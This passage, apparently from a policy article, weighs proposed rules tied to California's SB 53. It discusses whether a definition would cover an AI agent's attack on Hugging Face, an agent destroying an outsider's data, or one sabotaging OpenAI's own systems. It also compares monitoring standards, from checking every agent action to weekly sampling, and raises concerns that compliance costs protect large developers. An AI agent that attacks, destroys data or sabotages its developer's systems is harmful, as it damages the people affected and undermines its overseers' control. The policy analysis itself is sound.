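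That definition is much closer to a rule than "loss of control", and it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover an agent that destroyed an outsider's data without reading it, or one that sabotaged OpenAI's own systems. As reported, the other two proposals are mostly open standards. A developer could monitor every action its agents take or review a small sample once a week, and an assessor would have to decide whether that was enough.

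The request may also have served OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers from its heavier duties, so this effect would matter most if legislators later extended the new requirements to them. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, which will give legislators regular chances to extend the requirements or correct outdated rules.
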